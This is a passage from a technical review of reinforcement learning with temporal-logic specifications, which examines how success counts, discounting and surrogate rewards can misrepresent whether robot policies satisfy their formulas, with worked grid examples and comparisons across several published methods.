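Manganaris and colleagues also trained a robot arm to visit three places in a storage cabinet without hitting the wall or table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated rollouts, and the researchers then ran the same policy on a real arm. By the same calculation as before, 16 successes out of 16 give 95% confidence only that the true success rate is above 83%.

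### Counting accepting visits

No finite rollout can confirm success on a task such as "visit blue and green again and again". ACQL's test requires one complete loop without an unsafe step, which a finite rollout can confirm. ACQL passed in 62.5% to 82.5% of rollouts, depending on the robot, but a robot that stops after one loop would also pass.

DeepLTL and SemLTL instead count accepting visits, which usually correspond to completed rounds. On six tasks of this kind, DeepLTL averaged between 1.7 and 17.8 visits per episode, compared with 1.3 to 7.2 for GCRL-LTL. On the task with the lowest average, the robot completed fewer than two rounds per episode, which is weak evidence that it would continue forever.

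The count also mixes speed with reliability, so it can favour a fast policy that often gets stuck over a slower one that never does. A fixed reward for every accepting visit has the same flaw. SemLTL uses such a reward in training, so testing it by the count can't reveal the problem. Abate and colleagues acknowledge that discounting biases this objective and that correcting the bias would require more sophisticated rewards.

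For "end up in the yellow zone and stay there", the count measures how many steps the agent spends in the zone after it commits to staying. On robot tasks that required five subgoals and then staying put, SemLTL averaged 2,503 such steps and DeepLTL averaged 914. But a robot that stays for 2,503 steps and then leaves for good has violated the formula. Reporting how many robots were still in the zone at the end of the episode would better show whether they had settled there.

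### When the surrogate prefers the wrong policy

Exact model checking makes it possible to see when a surrogate leads the learner to the wrong policy. Shao and Kwiatkowska built a grid for this purpose, with the formula F G a ∧ G ¬c ("end up in a for good and never touch c"). The agent has two options:

- The top row has nine cells labelled a, followed by a dead end without the label. Its satisfaction probability is 0.
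- The gate leads with probability 0.8 to a distant cell labelled a, where the agent can stay forever, and otherwise to c. Its satisfaction probability is 0.8.

Their reward scheme generalizes the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues. An accepting visit pays at most U, and the payment can grow with the number of visits so far. After a payment of r, the discount factor is 1−r, and elsewhere it is γ. If every accepting visit pays U, the top row scores γ(1 − (1−U)⁹) and the gate scores 0.8γ¹⁰:

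| U | γ | Top row (true value 0) | Gate (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.28 |

With U = 0.5, nine visits earn almost the full score, and with γ = 0.9, discounting over the walk to the distant cell reduces the reward too much. The experimental results are consistent with this, although the experiments used rewards that grow with each visit. Starting from U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 stopped the agents from learning the optimal policy. Lowering U to 0.01 or raising γ to 0.995 did no harm.

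The paper states that U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95 are sufficient for this grid. The table shows that the top row would still be the best option with a fixed reward, which the paper's definition allows.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also compared their method with three earlier ones. On the gate task, the method of Hasanbeig and colleagues, which uses accepting-frontier rewards, failed to converge to the optimal policy. The methods of Hahn and colleagues and Bozkurt and colleagues converged more slowly than the new one. In the icy lake task, the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. Two versions of the new method reached the optimum there after about 150,000 steps, whereas the earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million.

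The choice of surrogate probably accounts for little of that gap. One of the two fast versions used fixed rewards, so it had the same objective as the method of Bozkurt and colleagues. It differed from their method in replaying each experience for every automaton state, and perhaps in details such as the starting Q-values.

In the deep-learning systems, too, a higher reward did not always mean a higher success rate. When the moving point had to reach one place and then another, ACQL had an average reward of 829.6 and succeeded in 83.8% of rollouts (67 of 80). The baseline with the large safety penalty averaged only 11.0 but succeeded in 98.8% (79 of 80). The reward counts steps spent near the final goal, whereas the formula only requires the point to get there. With only 80 rollouts per method and wide variation among ACQL's five policies, another set of training runs might reverse the difference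 in success rates.

Discounting can have a similar effect. On one of the DeepLTL tasks, GCRL-LTL succeeded in 64% of episodes and took 18 steps on average, while DeepLTL always succeeded but took 37. If every successful episode took the average number of steps, any discount factor below about 0.977 would give GCRL-LTL the higher score. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step because they value efficiency, even if it makes satisfaction slightly less likely, but on this task choosing the higher-scoring policy would lower the success rate by 36 percentage points.

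They also extend to many formulas a bound by Voloshin and colleagues on how much the alternative, discounting only accepting visits, can lose. The policy that maximizes this score has a satisfaction probability within

2 · ln(1/γ) · O

of the best, where O is the largest average number of accepting visits that any policy makes on runs that violate the formula. With γ = 0.99 and O = 5, the loss is at most about 0.10. With O = 1,000, the bound is 20, which says nothing about a probability. For F goal, O is 0 because a run that never reaches the goal never accepts. For other formulas, O depends on the unknown environment. The experiments with DeepLTL don't include this alternative, so they don't show how the two kinds of discounting compare in practice.

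Manganaris and colleagues compared two safety objectives on the same tasks. ACQL normally predicts whether the lowest future safety margin will be positive. When they replaced this with a prediction of the discounted total of future violations, the success rate on tasks with obstacles fell from 75.4% to 4.6%, even with the best of the four limits they tried on the total. Both objectives penalize violations, so the gap may mainly reflect how hard each quantity is for a neural network to predict.

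### When the labels are wrong

Model checking and rollouts both evaluate a policy using the labels, so neither can detect a mistake in the labelling function. If the function labels a burning cell as safe, an agent can stand in that cell throughout training and still pass every test of G ¬fire. The simulated experiments above take the labelling function as given, so their success rates don't measure how much such mistakes would matter. Abate and colleagues leave real robots with unknown labelling functions to future work.
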